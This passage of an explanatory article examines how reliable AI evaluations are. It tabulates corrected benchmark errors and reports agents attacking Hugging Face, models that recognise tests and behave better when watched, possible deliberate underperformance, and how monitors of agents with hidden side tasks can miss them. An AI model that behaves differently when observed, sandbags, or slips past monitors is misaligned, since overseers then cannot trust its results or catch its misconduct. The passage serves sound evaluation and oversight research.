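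The Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered what its agents had done.

| What was wrong | Who found it | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had published it | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it |
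| Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | At least eight months | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Epoch AI, its maker | About 19 months for the oldest problems | Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 |
| A mistake in METR's time horizons | METR does not say | Possibly a year | Recent values fell by up to 20 per cent |
| An unfair comparison of Astra with Sol | ARC Prize's separate scores exposed it | Less than a month | TNW corrected its coverage |
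| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Three days after it ended | OpenAI paused some training |

Konstantinov could publish his results but could not stop the spread of vernalization, whereas most of the AI evaluators could correct their own scores without anyone's permission. But a list of published corrections cannot show how many errors remain, and some of the corrected errors were in widely used tests for over a year before anyone found them.

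### Tests that an AI system can detect

Measuring a wheat plant doesn't change how it grows, but METR reports that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better when they know it.

Repeating the test does not solve this. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 20 real tasks, but recognises 9 of every 10 tests as tests and behaves well in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only about 1 test in 200, however many they run. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities and so look less dangerous than it is.

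METR is exploring more realistic simulations, though it does not know whether they can be made realistic enough. It is also looking for signs in a model's internal activity and written reasoning that the model has recognised a test. Companies could also track and investigate misbehaviour in ordinary use, which avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the investigation starts only after something has gone wrong.

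### AI systems that evaluate AI

Evaluators also rely on AI because there is too much material for people to read. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people see about 50 of them. The low block rate alone doesn't show whether the agents rarely misbehave or the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

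METR tested such monitors by giving agents an extra task alongside their ordinary one and asking another model to spot which agents were doing it. METR knew which agents these were, so it could count how many the monitor missed. The results depended on how strong the monitor was compared with the agent. This is a problem for a company whose newest model is its strongest, because it has no stronger model to use as the monitor.

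Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than it seems. If two reviewers each miss a tenth of all faults, independently of each other, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they learned from similar data and tend to miss the same faults, it could be as many as one in ten. OpenAI used GPT-5 to check whether GPT-5.2 and two competitors' models had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, and other models judged the results. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

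AI reviewers have still been useful, since they helped find many of the faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found more broken tasks than the agents did. But the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the automatic filter had flagged, so the true number could be higher. OpenAI could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed by giving the engineers a random sample of the other 445.
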